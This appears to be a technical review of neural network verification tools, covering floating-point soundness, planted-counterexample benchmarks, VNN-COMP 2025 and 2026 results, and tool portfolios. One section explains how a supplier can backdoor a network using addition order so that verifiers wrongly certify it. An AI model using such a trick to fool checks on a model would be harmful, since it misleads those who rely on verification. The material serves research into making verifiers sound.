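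*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) handles larger models but without the guarantee. It applies a method based on zonotopes to BERT-tiny, a text classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and to GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million. For GPT-2, it checks whether the predicted next word stays the same when the numbers that represent the input change slightly. The method estimates its approximation error and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. Some answers were wrong with a factor of 1.5, but none were in 450 tests with a factor of 2. The larger factor also reduced the share of predictions that passed, from 54% to 40% at a perturbation of 0.002.

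Those tests looked for counterexamples by random sampling and gradient attacks, so they can't prove that a factor of 2 is always enough. Only this weaker kind of assurance exists even for GPT-2, which is thousands of times smaller than the largest language models in use.

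## Wrong answers: rounding, hidden counterexamples and checkable proofs

A soundness theorem applies to an algorithm that calculates with exact real numbers, but the program that implements it rounds most results and may contain bugs. The network also rounds when it runs, perhaps differently from the verifier. Running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes a wrong "sat", but a verifier that wrongly answers "unsat" provides no input to test.

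### Rounding inside the verifier

Single precision, a number format common in GPU programs, keeps about seven significant digits, so neighbouring numbers near 1,000 are about 0.00006 apart. If a verifier subtracts two scores of that size and gets a lower bound of 0.0001 on the margin, the exact bound may well be negative.

Outward rounding prevents this. The verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so each range still contains the exact value. The ranges grow slightly at each step.

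Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe two attacks from 2021 on verifiers without such protection. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the mixed-integer solvers that some verifiers use. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the running network. Sound bound propagation doesn't have the solver's weakness, and the second attack fails if the verifier and the network use the same precision. The newer attacks by Szász and colleagues have neither limitation.

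### A network that changes when it runs

Their attacks use the fact that floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, (2^53 + 1) − 2^53 gives 0 because 2^53 + 1 can't be represented exactly and rounds to 2^53. Reordering the sum as (2^53 − 2^53) + 1 gives the correct value, 1.

An attacker can build this difference into a network. Suppose the attacker adds the term 2·(t − 1) to the margin of the two-neuron example, where t = 2^53 + 1 − 2^53. In exact arithmetic, t is 1 and the term is 0, so the margin still lies between 0.5 and 2. On a machine that adds from left to right, t is 0 and the term is −2. The margin then lies between −1.5 and 0, and the network fails on every input in the box. The proof of robustness remains correct only for exact arithmetic.

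Outward rounding catches this only if the verifier adds in the same order as the machine. Adding from left to right, the verifier finds that t lies in [0, 2], which includes the machine's result of 0. In the other order, it gets exactly 1 and misses the backdoor. The range from interval arithmetic always contains the exact value, but Szász and colleagues prove that, in general, it is guaranteed to contain the running network's value only if the verifier has information about which order of operations gives the lowest or highest result.

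On parallel hardware, the order of arithmetic operations can vary between runs, so a verifier would have to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that does this, and they argue that it would take far more computation. Their backdoored networks misled every verifier they tested. Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help unless the deployed network also uses it.

These backdoors need an attacker who supplies the network and knows the machine it will run on, so they don't show that ordinary networks behave this way. A milder form of the problem occurs without an attacker. In the 2025 competition, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another.

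One way to narrow the gap is to run the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit. Integer sums are also the same in any order unless they overflow. The collision-avoidance networks that PyRAT analysed for Airbus come close to this, because they calculate mostly in 8-bit integers.

Another approach is to use general software verifiers to check the code that implements the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight of them on 912 problems, with and without added code for the mathematical functions. CBMC with functions from the CORE-MATH library gave the most correct answers, 375, but it also raised 69 false alarms and reached no verdict on the other 468 problems. ESBMC made no mistakes when it ran without added functions, but answered only 162. PeSCo was the only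 tool that declared false properties true, between 10 and 27 times depending on the functions.

### Counterexamples hidden by training

Bugs can do more damage than rounding, and they are hard to find by comparing tools. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may still be wrong. SoundnessBench, the set of 26 small models with 206 planted counterexamples, avoids this problem because each counterexample shows that the property being checked is false.

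Zhou and colleagues had to balance two conflicting training goals, planting errors and resisting attacks. They found that a large error at a planted point makes the point easy to find, so they stop rewarding the error during training once the wrong class leads by 0.01. On four test settings, this raised the average number of hidden counterexamples from at most 1.2 out of ten to between 5.8 and 10.

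To make the network resist attacks, the training repeatedly attacks it and corrects it at the points the attack finds. Correcting one point tends to undo earlier corrections, so each training step uses the attack points from the last 300 rounds. Training on only the latest round's points hid no counterexamples. The benchmark also includes 260 instances without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

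Zhou and colleagues then gave each verifier 100 seconds per instance:

| Verifier | False properties it declared proved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, activation splits | 10, on two networks with average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, activation splits | 10, on the same two networks |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29, on a tanh network and two small vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | none |
| PyRAT | none |

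α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a small window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. The library assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width, and silently computed wrong bounds when it didn't. Its developers have since fixed this. Marabou's developers suspect that their errors come from the way Marabou uses part of Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown.

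PyRAT produced no false proofs, but this is weaker evidence of its reliability than it looks. It proved nothing, true or false, on the pooling and tanh networks, even where no counterexample was planted, and it could not run on the transformers. The same caveat applies to the 2024 version of Marabou, which also proved nothing on the pooling and tanh networks and no longer supported the transformers.

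The benchmark also detects only large errors. To measure its sensitivity, Zhou and colleagues broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the computed ranges. No false proof appeared until the ranges were at least 26% too narrow. When they instead made the tools discard new cases at random, no false proof appeared until at least 38% were discarded. Ordinary rounding errors are far smaller, so passing SoundnessBench is almost no evidence that a tool is free of them.

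### Formulas with known answers

The correct answers in the SAT ReLU competition benchmark are known because its networks are built from logical formulas instead of trained. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer, using gadgets like those in the NP-completeness proof. One output reaches 1 if the formula is true, and a second is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the first output at least 1 and keep the second at 0 or below, so one exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

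This gives a reliable label for both outcomes, whereas SoundnessBench has certain labels only for its false properties. But all the networks have the same simple structure, so a bug in how a verifier handles pooling layers would go unnoticed. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and Vibecheck gave no wrong answers. CORA gave one. It solved all 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so its mistake was on a satisfiable one.

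### Which counterexamples count

When tools disagree, the competition requires the tool that reports a counterexample to prove it. The organisers run the network on the submitted input, and if the violation is real, every tool that answered "unsat" loses 150 points. The organisers must therefore decide what to do when rounding makes the violation appear on one machine but not another.

Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, which can make a true property count as violated. Suppose the two-neuron network has to keep its margin above 0.49995. The property holds, because the true minimum is 0.5, reached at the point (1, 0). That is only 0.00005 above the limit, so with a tolerance of 0.0001 this point would count as a counterexample, and a verifier with a correct proof would lose 150 points.

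The 2025 results show how much this matters. The organisers scored that year both without a tolerance and with one of a millionth. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists the wrong answers under each scheme, and Ladner and colleagues list those for 2026:

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, small tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
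| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Each penalty that the tolerance added in 2025 also removed one proof from the tool's accepted total. NeuralSAT, for example, went from 5 penalties to 17 and from 1,382 accepted proofs to 1,370. PyRAT lost two proofs even though it ran on a CPU that year, where its rounding is safe. Those two may well be correct proofs of the original property.

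The 2026 rule treats inputs and outputs differently:

- The input has to lie inside the permitted set exactly, with no tolerance.
- The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, on a CPU.
- If this output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns 10 points and proves "unsat" answers wrong.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the counterexample still earns 10 points but can't be used against other tools.

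In the example with the margin of 0.49995, a tool that reports the point (1, 0) and a tool that proves the property would each get 10 points, even though their answers contradict each other. The wrong answer no longer lowers the other tool's score. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise because the reference program also rounds. Fixing the program's version makes borderline verdicts repeatable, though some might differ under another version.

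### NeuralSAT's penalties on the sentence classifiers

NeuralSAT received 94 penalties in 2026, 86 on the sentence classifiers and 8 on SoundnessBench. The competition report lists wrong answers and missing counterexamples together in one table, so a penalty can mean either that a tool claimed to have proved a false property or that the organisers rejected its counterexample. A false proof would be a fault in the verifier's reasoning, while a rejected counterexample may be off by a rounding error.

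α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 sentence-classifier instances, finding 418 true properties and 662 false ones. NeuralSAT got credit for 390 proofs and 573 counterexamples. Adding the 86 penalties to the 573 gives 659, close to the 662 violations that exist. This is what we would expect if NeuralSAT had found nearly every violation and the organisers had rejected 86 of its counterexamples. But the sum would be the same if NeuralSAT had declared 86 false properties proved, so it can't decide the matter.

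Better evidence is that the same commit of NeuralSAT scored 99 out of 100 on this benchmark the year before, in 2025, and drew at most 17 penalties in the whole regular track. False proofs would have lost it points then too, because other tools found real counterexamples. The competition's random choice of instances is unlikely to explain such a jump in penalties. The rule for checking counterexamples had become stricter, which may explain it.

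Among other tools on the same benchmark, nnenum received 54 penalties and Agate, an early prototype, received 661. Agate's developer blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, which confirms that the organisers penalise tools for rejected counterexamples.

A tiny rounding error in the input could get a counterexample rejected. Attacks often push a point to the edge of the box, and if the box ends at 0.1, the nearest single-precision number is about 0.1000000015, which is outside. Rejected counterexamples are therefore the likelier explanation for the 86 penalties, although the published totals don't prove it. A tool can avoid such rejections by rounding its counterexamples inward and rerunning the network on them before reporting them.

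On SoundnessBench the evidence is more balanced. The 2026 version has 60 instances on two networks, with only common layer types:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Since all five tools have 14 accepted proofs, there are probably 14 true properties and 46 false ones. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would then have been penalized on false properties, but again the totals fit both explanations. Vibecheck's record is the most convincing because it answered 53 instances without a penalty, while PyRAT answered only 21. α,β-CROWN's 45 counterexamples are impressive given that SuperSimple's plain attack found none, though α,β-CROWN's team proposed the benchmark.

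Without the penalties on these two benchmarks, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and passed PyRAT by 52 points.

### When an unsupported "unsat" pays

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. That accuracy is hard to reach on most benchmarks, but not on one whose proposers have already removed every image that an attack can break. If no tool finds a counterexample, a wrong guess of "robust" is also scored as correct.

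SobolBox bases its "unsat" answers only on sampling, yet on the image generators it got credit for nine proofs, one more than any other tool. It also got two penalties. Nobody had a counterexample for the extra property, so SobolBox's answer counted as a proof under the rules.

The same gap in the rules leaves ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformers unresolved. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou reported every instance of the transformer benchmark as proved in 2023, but this later turned out to be unsound. ACT also received seven penalties in 2026 on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits. Other tools had proved 64 of the benchmark's 72 properties and disproved the remaining eight. ACT got the 64 right and found one valid counterexample, so all seven penalties concern false properties. For each one, ACT either declared the property proved or submitted an invalid counterexample.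 Neither fact shows that its transformer proofs are wrong, but checkable proofs would be very useful here.

To catch bad bounds, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside the network stay within the computed ranges. In the two-neuron example, the input (1, 1) gives z2 = 3, so a computed upper limit of 2.5 for z2 would reveal a bug. The check takes little computation and works for any method that computes ranges, but it misses errors that no sample exposes.

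### Safe rounding and its price

PyRAT gave up safe rounding when it moved to a GPU for 2026, but it received no penalties in either year under the stricter scoring. That is reassuring, but a rounding error changes an answer only when a bound is very close to zero, and few competition instances are designed to test this.

The GPU tools mostly depend on rounding errors being small. α,β-CROWN can calculate in 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which makes these errors about 500 million times smaller but doesn't guarantee a limit on their total. Exact fractions were too slow for Reluplex's search, so it makes sense for Marabou to search with fast arithmetic and check the result exactly afterwards.

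### Proofs that another program can check

A certificate for "unsat" consists of a list of splits and, for each final case, a short calculation that rules the case out. The two-neuron example needs one split, on neuron 2. If neuron 2 is inactive, the certificate points to the equation

m − 1.5 − a1 + a2 = 0.

Here m is at most 0 by the negated property, a1 is at least 0, and a2 is 0. The left side is therefore at most −1.5, so it can't be zero. If neuron 2 is active, write s1 for a1 − z1 and s2 for a2 − z2. Combining the network's equations gives

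m − 1.5 + x1 − s1 + s2 = 0,

where x1 is at most 1, s1 is at least 0 and s2 is 0. The left side is at most −0.5, which is again a contradiction.

A checker has to confirm that the split covers both states of the neuron, combine the equations with the weights in the certificate, and add up the limits. It doesn't search, so it can be a small program that uses exact fractions. The verifier can find the weights with floating-point numbers or even with buggy code, because if the weights are wrong, the sum won't show a contradiction and the checker will reject the proof.

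This suits Marabou, whose linear solver already produces such weights. The proof grows with the number of cases and tightened limits, so shortening proofs has become a research topic, as in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on proofs, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, which Ladner and colleagues cite. A search over neuron states can use a shorter certificate that lists only the splits. The checker then has to solve a linear program for each case, which takes more computation and makes the result depend on the checker's own solver being correct.

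In GPU bound propagation, the slopes α and the multipliers β could serve as the certificate. Any slope from 0 to 1 and any β of at least 0 gives a valid bound, so a checker could skip the tuning, repeat the backward substitution once per case with the final values and safe rounding, and see whether the bound is still positive.

The obstacle is the amount of data. The slopes for one small digit classifier took up about 1.5 GB during the search, and even 100 bytes for each of the 1.1 billion subproblems in the quadrotor proof would add up to 110 GB.

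When PyRAT splits the input set, a certificate could be a list of boxes that together cover it. The checker would have to analyse each box again and could skip only the analyses that failed during the search. When every split makes two parts, a search that ends with n boxes has n − 1 failed analyses, so checking takes about half as many analyses as the search. In the two-neuron example, PyRAT needs five analyses, two of which fail, and a checker would repeat the other three. This would catch a bug in the search, but it would catch a bug in a transfer rule only if the checker has its own implementation of that rule.

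The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA raises the same issue. A checker that translated the pooling layer independently would have rejected the false proofs, while one that reused the library's translation would have accepted them. Checking a certificate also can't show that the verifier parsed the property incorrectly. The first version of the competition's property format had no well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in what they accepted. The 2026 version has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several languages.

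Ladner and colleagues name proofs for every "unsat" answer as a long-term goal of the competition. Requiring them would disqualify SobolBox's sampled answers and settle whether ACT's 200 transformer proofs are valid. It would still not show whether the network behaves the same way on the machine where it is deployed.

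## Vibecheck and tool portfolios: does variety of methods help?

Until checkable proofs are common, the usual way to gain confidence in an "unsat" answer is to run a second verifier and see whether it gives the same answer. A second verifier may also solve instances that the first one can't. Both uses depend on differences between the tools, and the leading tools are becoming more alike. Vibecheck, which came second in 2026, combines methods from several of them in one program.

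### A verifier written in two months

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. According to Ladner and colleagues, this took two months. The developers call the tool "vibe-coded", which usually means a person describes what a program should do and a model writes the code. Bak describes the experience in a blog post, *Verifying Neural Networks with Vibe Coding* (2026).

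Vibecheck computes linear bounds and tunes their slopes, as α-CROWN does. It also uses zonotopes, star sets and a mixed-integer solver. It splits cases with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new". They don't mention learned clauses, the distinctive part of NeuralSAT.

It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties. It solved every instance in ten of the 24 benchmarks. More than half of its 65-point deficit comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples.

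Wehbe and Bak also work on nnenum, which relies mainly on one method, star sets, and solved 1,378 instances. Vibecheck, which combines several methods, solved more than twice as many. The combination may not explain the difference, because Vibecheck ran on a GPU and nnenum didn't, and nnenum entered only about half of the benchmarks. Measuring what each method contributes would require switching them off one at a time, which the competition doesn't do.

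Vibecheck is better evidence about how much work it takes to write a verifier. α,β-CROWN builds on papers that go back to 2018, and CEA has developed PyRAT since 2019. Vibecheck took two months to write, and it beat PyRAT and nearly matched α,β-CROWN. But those two months don't include the work of developing the ideas, most of which other groups had published over many years. Bak also knew the field well, having published on nnenum's method since 2020 and co-written the report on the 2021 competition.

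The competition probably helped too. Its benchmarks and past results are public, so a coding agent can run its program on thousands of problems, compare the answers with those of established tools, and correct the code. A new kind of network or property has no reference answers, so writing a verifier for it with an agent may be much harder.

### How the families have converged

The best tools in both 2025 and 2026 combined linear bound propagation on a GPU with branch and bound. Other tools have adopted parts of this recipe, and α,β-CROWN has adopted methods from elsewhere:

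| Tool | Original approach | Later additions | Still distinctive |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | mixed-integer solving, cuts from refuted cases | splits for general nonlinear functions |
| NeuralSAT | SAT-style search | parallel search on a GPU, mixed-integer solving | learned clauses and restarts |
| Marabou | simplex with lazy splitting | CROWN bounds at every search state | flexible queries, checkable proofs |
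| PyRAT | zonotopes | neuron splits on a GPU, multipliers tuned by gradient ascent | error terms shared between networks |

NeuralSAT has used α,β-CROWN's bounding library since its first version, so its method was never wholly separate from α,β-CROWN's. The published techniques no longer depend on that library, because Bright, the tool from the University of Kent, has its own GPU implementation of them.

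The competition causes some of this convergence. Every team can see the same benchmarks, choose a machine with a GPU, and gain points by copying what worked for the winner. Developers whose tools serve other purposes have less reason to change them. NNV, for example, still runs its star-set analyses on a CPU, and it can return the whole set of inputs that violate a property, for which the competition awards no extra points.

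### Measuring what one tool adds

A total score doesn't show whether two tools solve the same instances, but two other measures account for this overlap. For any group of tools S, let v(S) be the number of instances that at least one tool in S solves.

The **marginal contribution** of a tool is v(all tools) − v(all tools except this one). It counts the instances that only this tool solves.

The **Shapley value** is a game-theory method for dividing a joint gain among players. Suppose the tools join a group one at a time, in random order, and each gets one point for every instance it solves that no earlier member had solved. A tool's Shapley value is its average score over all possible orders. If k tools solve an instance, each of them is equally likely to join before the others, so the instance adds 1/k of a point to each one's Shapley value.

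On the VGG-16 benchmark, for example, all four tools with results solved the same 15 instances. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved a 16th, and α,β-CROWN alone solved the last two.

| Tool | Solved | Marginal contribution | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 18 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Vibecheck | 16 | 0 | 4.25 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 0 | 3.75 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 0 | 3.75 |

PyRAT's Shapley value is 15/4. Vibecheck's is half a point higher because of the one instance that only it and α,β-CROWN solved. α,β-CROWN gets the same half point, plus two points for the instances that only it solved. The Shapley values add up to 18, the number of instances solved by at least one tool.

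Suppose someone enters an exact copy of α,β-CROWN. Each copy then has a marginal contribution of 0, because the portfolio loses no instances unless both are removed, in which case it loses two. Their Shapley values are about 4.33 each. Marginal contributions therefore shrink as tools become more alike, even if no tool gets worse, so a low marginal contribution doesn't mean the method is useless.

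### Evidence that verifiers complement each other

The Leiden thesis *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) used both measures to compare eight complete verifiers on 79 image classifiers, 41 for handwritten digits and 38 for CIFAR-10 photographs. Its chapter on the state of the art found that the best verifiers complement one another. The main experiment tested whether each network was robust at 100 images with ε = 0.012. Five of the verifiers ran on CPUs (Marabou, nnenum, Neurify, VeriNet and an early branch-and-bound tool) and three on GPUs (α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and BaDNB). The whole study took about one GPU-year and 16 CPU-years.

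König ran each tool with its default settings, as a user without specialist knowledge would. The table shows how many questions at least one tool in each group answered:

| Networks | Questions | CPU tools | GPU tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ReLU | 2,500 | 1,913 | 2,308 |
| Digits, tanh | 600 | 556 | 319 |
| Digits, sigmoid | 600 | 581 | 307 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 2,500 | 972 | 2,364 |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | 600 | 0 | 497 |
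| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | 600 | 0 | 547 |

The difference is clearest on the tanh networks. VeriNet, which combines symbolic intervals with a gradient-based search for counterexamples, was the only CPU tool that could handle them. On the digits it answered at least 237 questions that neither α,β-CROWN nor MN-BaB could answer. On CIFAR-10 it answered none, while the two GPU tools together answered 497. So the better choice depended on the images as well as the activation function.

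Other figures in the study are less informative than they look, such as the number of questions that every tool solved. On the digit networks with ReLUs, 1,913 questions were solved by at least one of the five CPU tools, but only 42 were solved by all five. That could mean that the tools have very different strengths, or just that one of them was weak. Marginal contributions are less sensitive to a weak tool, because it lowers another tool's contribution only if it solves a question that only that other tool had solved.

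The study used tools from around 2022. α,β-CROWN has since gained GenBaB, which splits curved functions such as tanh, so VeriNet's lead on the digits may have disappeared. The competition results show how much the leading tools still complement each other in 2026.

### What a portfolio would have solved in 2026

A portfolio is a set of tools that a user runs on the same problem. It solves an instance if at least one of the tools does. The competition's totals for each benchmark put limits on how much the tools' results overlap, but don't show the exact overlap.

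α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in the regular track, so all the other tools together could add at most 209, or 6.6%. The one addition we can be sure of is a counterexample on Tiny ImageNet, where Vibecheck found 39 and α,β-CROWN found 38. Accepting ACT's disputed proofs for the vision transformers would add 77 more, and accepting SobolBox's sampled answers would add at least one. On the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved all 245 instances, which left nothing for a portfolio to add.

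α,β-CROWN, in turn, solved at least 15 instances that no other tool did, 13 on traffic signs and two on VGG-16. Together, the other tools solved at least 3,110 instances, not counting ACT's transformer proofs or SobolBox's results. Vibecheck alone solved all but two of these. Before Vibecheck appeared, no other tool had come close to this.

A portfolio helps more when none of its members dominates. PyRAT solved 2,679 instances and NeuralSAT solved 2,637. Adding up the higher number of proofs and the higher number of counterexamples on each benchmark gives a minimum for what the two solved together. On the vision transformers, NeuralSAT did better on the first hundred instances and PyRAT on the second, so counting each hundred separately raises the minimum from 70 proofs to 91. Together, the two tools solved at least 2,820 instances, 141 more than PyRAT alone. This is still far below α,β-CROWN's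 total, although the true figure for the pair could be higher.

Some researchers see no need for a second tool. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses only α,β-CROWN to verify networks trained on handwritten digits and on images of frost on Mars, citing the tool's "clear superiority" in recent years. The competition results support this choice for someone who can configure the tool well.

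A second tool helps much more without that tuning. In the comparison that NeuralSAT's developers ran on 12 benchmarks from 2024, adding NeuralSAT to an untuned α,β-CROWN would have solved at least 431 more instances, compared with 434 more from tuning α,β-CROWN. The developers had been able to study these benchmarks beforehand, so NeuralSAT's gain may not carry over to new ones.

### Choosing a tool for each problem

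The drawback of a portfolio is the machine time it uses. The time limits in the regular track add up to 132 hours per tool, so running all 13 tools one after another could take more than 1,700 hours. Running them at the same time shortens the wait but needs 13 machines.

Algorithm selection avoids most of this computation by running only the tool that seems most suitable. *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017* (2018) defines a selector as a function that assigns each instance one algorithm from a portfolio, so as to minimise a measure such as total running time. The selector learns from past results and features of the instance. For neural networks, useful features might include the number of inputs that vary, the types of layer and the number of unstable neurons.

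Even a crude rule, using whichever of PyRAT and NeuralSAT does better on each benchmark, solves 2,785 instances without running any instance twice. That is 106 more than PyRAT alone. The rule relies on hindsight, so a real selector would probably do somewhat worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. But a selector could also do better by choosing separately for each instance, as the vision transformer results show. If α,β-CROWN is added, the same rule gains almost nothing unless we trust ACT's results.

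Researchers who verify ordinary software have more experience with portfolios. *Verification Artifacts in Cooperative Verification* (2019) describes a sequential portfolio at Microsoft for checking device drivers, which ran the tool Corral for up to 1,400 seconds and then switched to Yogi. Other programs run several strategies in parallel and take the first result. In 2019, systematic research on such combinations was rare in software verification. By 2025, according to *CHCVerif* (2025), about a third of the entries in the main software verification competition used a portfolio or some form of selection.

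*Algorithm Selection for Software Verification using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) tested Graves, a selector that represents a program as a graph and uses a neural network to predict which verifier will do best. With selection time included, Graves solved 9.3% more problems than the best single verifier and was 184% faster on average. Selection can't help with the 106 test problems that no verifier in the portfolio could solve. Later work uses larger portfolios. *MFH* (2025), for example, describes a selector tested with 20 verifiers on more than 15,000 tasks.

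We can't assume that neural network verifiers would gain as much. Selecting among tools helps when different tools do best on different problems, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN or Vibecheck came first, alone or tied, on every regular benchmark except the vision transformers. Choosing settings may matter more than choosing tools. α,β-CROWN's many configurations already form a portfolio of sorts, and its developers pick one by hand for each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Konstantin Kaulen and Holger Hoos on configuring α,β-CROWN automatically.

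A mixed portfolio can also use hardware that would otherwise sit idle. König points out that a GPU verifier occupies the whole GPU for a single query, while CPU verifiers can work on one query per core. The GPU machine that most teams chose in 2026 also has 32 virtual cores, so a CPU tool such as nnenum could run beside α,β-CROWN without slowing it much, provided that α,β-CROWN doesn't need many of those cores.

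### Agreement as a check

Anyone can check a counterexample, so only "unsat" answers depend on the tool's reliability. If a portfolio accepts the first answer it gets, its "unsat" answers are only as reliable as those of its least reliable tool. Adding ACT or SobolBox would increase both the number of accepted proofs and the risk that some are false.

The user could instead accept a proof only if two tools agree. This makes false proofs less likely but leaves more instances undecided. When only one tool has a proof, the user has to choose between broader coverage and more trustworthy answers.

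PyRAT produced 1,586 proofs in 2026, so it could have confirmed at most that many of α,β-CROWN's 1,982. It would have left at least 39 of the 127 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 64 of the 139 on Tiny ImageNet unconfirmed. These hard instances also require the most computation and the most complicated code to prove. Vibecheck produced 1,947 proofs, so it could have confirmed many more than PyRAT.

Running several tools is also useful when their results disagree. One benchmark in the extended track has 50 instances about an adaptive cruise control system. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT must therefore each have found a counterexample to at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved. No tool was penalized, so these counterexamples must have violated the property only within the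 permitted tolerance. A user who ran only α,β-CROWN would not have learned that the property holds so narrowly, if it holds at all.

### Shared code and shared mistakes

The value of running a second verifier depends on whether the two tools make mistakes independently. Suppose two verifiers each wrongly prove one in every 1,000 false properties. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one in a million. If a tenth of each tool's errors comes from code they share, both are wrong on at least one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

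The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA was an error of this kind. It led α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to false proofs on the same two networks, so their agreement would have made those proofs look more reliable. PyRAT proved nothing on those networks, so requiring its agreement would have blocked the false proofs along with any true ones.

α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck also rely on the same commercial solver, Gurobi, for at least some of their work. The ready-made parsers for the new property format carry a similar risk, since a mistake in one could make every tool that uses it verify the wrong property. There are also fewer independent teams than tools, since Vibecheck and nnenum share two developers, and NNV and n2v come from the same group at Vanderbilt University.

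Writing separate code doesn't guarantee independent errors either. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so different programmers get them wrong, sometimes through different mistakes.

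Different verifiers might make errors on the same difficult inputs, such as pooling layers with unusual settings, bounds very close to zero, and ambiguous properties. If several teams use the same AI model to write their verifiers, the model's mistakes could also end up in all of their programs, even if the teams share no code. Vibecheck's clean record in 2026 gives no sign of such errors, but one program can't show whether other AI-written verifiers would repeat its mistakes.

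Some developers try to limit what their tools share with other verifiers. alabsystems' *ny*, a new verifier written in Rust, doesn't let any outside solver for linear programming, mixed-integer programming, SAT or SMT affect its answers. It also tracks rounding errors and reruns the network on each counterexample before reporting it. Excluding outside solvers keeps out their errors, but the developers have to get all of the solving code right themselves, and a mature solver used by thousands of people may well contain fewer errors than a new one.

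Correlated errors make a second tool less useful, but it still has some value. Knight and Leveson showed that failures are not independent, but they did not show that all versions fail together. Even tools that share a library can behave differently. On the encoded 3-SAT formulas, SuperSimple received 14 penalties and α,β-CROWN received none, although both rely on auto_LiRPA. The penalties may have been for rejected counterexamples, in which case they came from SuperSimple's attack rather than the library's bounds.

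The best tool for cross-checking a verifier's result is therefore one that uses a different method and different code but can still solve the instance. PyRAT differs from α,β-CROWN in both method and code, but it often fails to solve the instance. Vibecheck usually succeeds, and its developers don't list α,β-CROWN's library among its components, but its bounding method is similar to α,β-CROWN's. A small proof checker would be more useful than either tool.

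### Ideas that move between families

Developing several families of methods can also help indirectly, when developers build an idea from one tool into another. α,β-CROWN's cuts from refuted cases, which resemble the learned clauses of SAT solvers, added 11 verified instances on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in its developers' own tests. By comparison, other sound tools certainly add only one instance, a counterexample, to α,β-CROWN's 2026 results. They may add more, but a method built into the strongest program can work together with its bounds, which separate programs in a portfolio cannot do.

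Developers of logic-based tools also adopt ideas from other methods. Marabou now computes CROWN bounds, and Elsaleh and colleagues added a memory of earlier conflicts to it. NeuralSAT's developers have also turned to abstract interpretation. Ladner and colleagues cite two 2026 papers by NeuralSAT's developers on new abstract domains, one of them intended for large GPT models.

This doesn't require every family to maintain a competitive tool. α,β-CROWN's developers could have taken clause learning directly from the SAT literature, and Wehbe and Bak put most of the main methods into one program within two months. If developers can adopt methods from publications alone, a research prototype that tests one new idea may be a better use of effort than a complete verifier that has to support every benchmark.

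But a prototype can leave out the problems that matter in practice. The first NeuralSAT papers did not establish how much learned clauses contribute on large image networks. A later implementation inside α,β-CROWN showed that conflicts help there only after a program has shortened them. Similarly, PyRAT's developers could support the 2026 format's questions about several networks because they already had a working zonotope-based tool.
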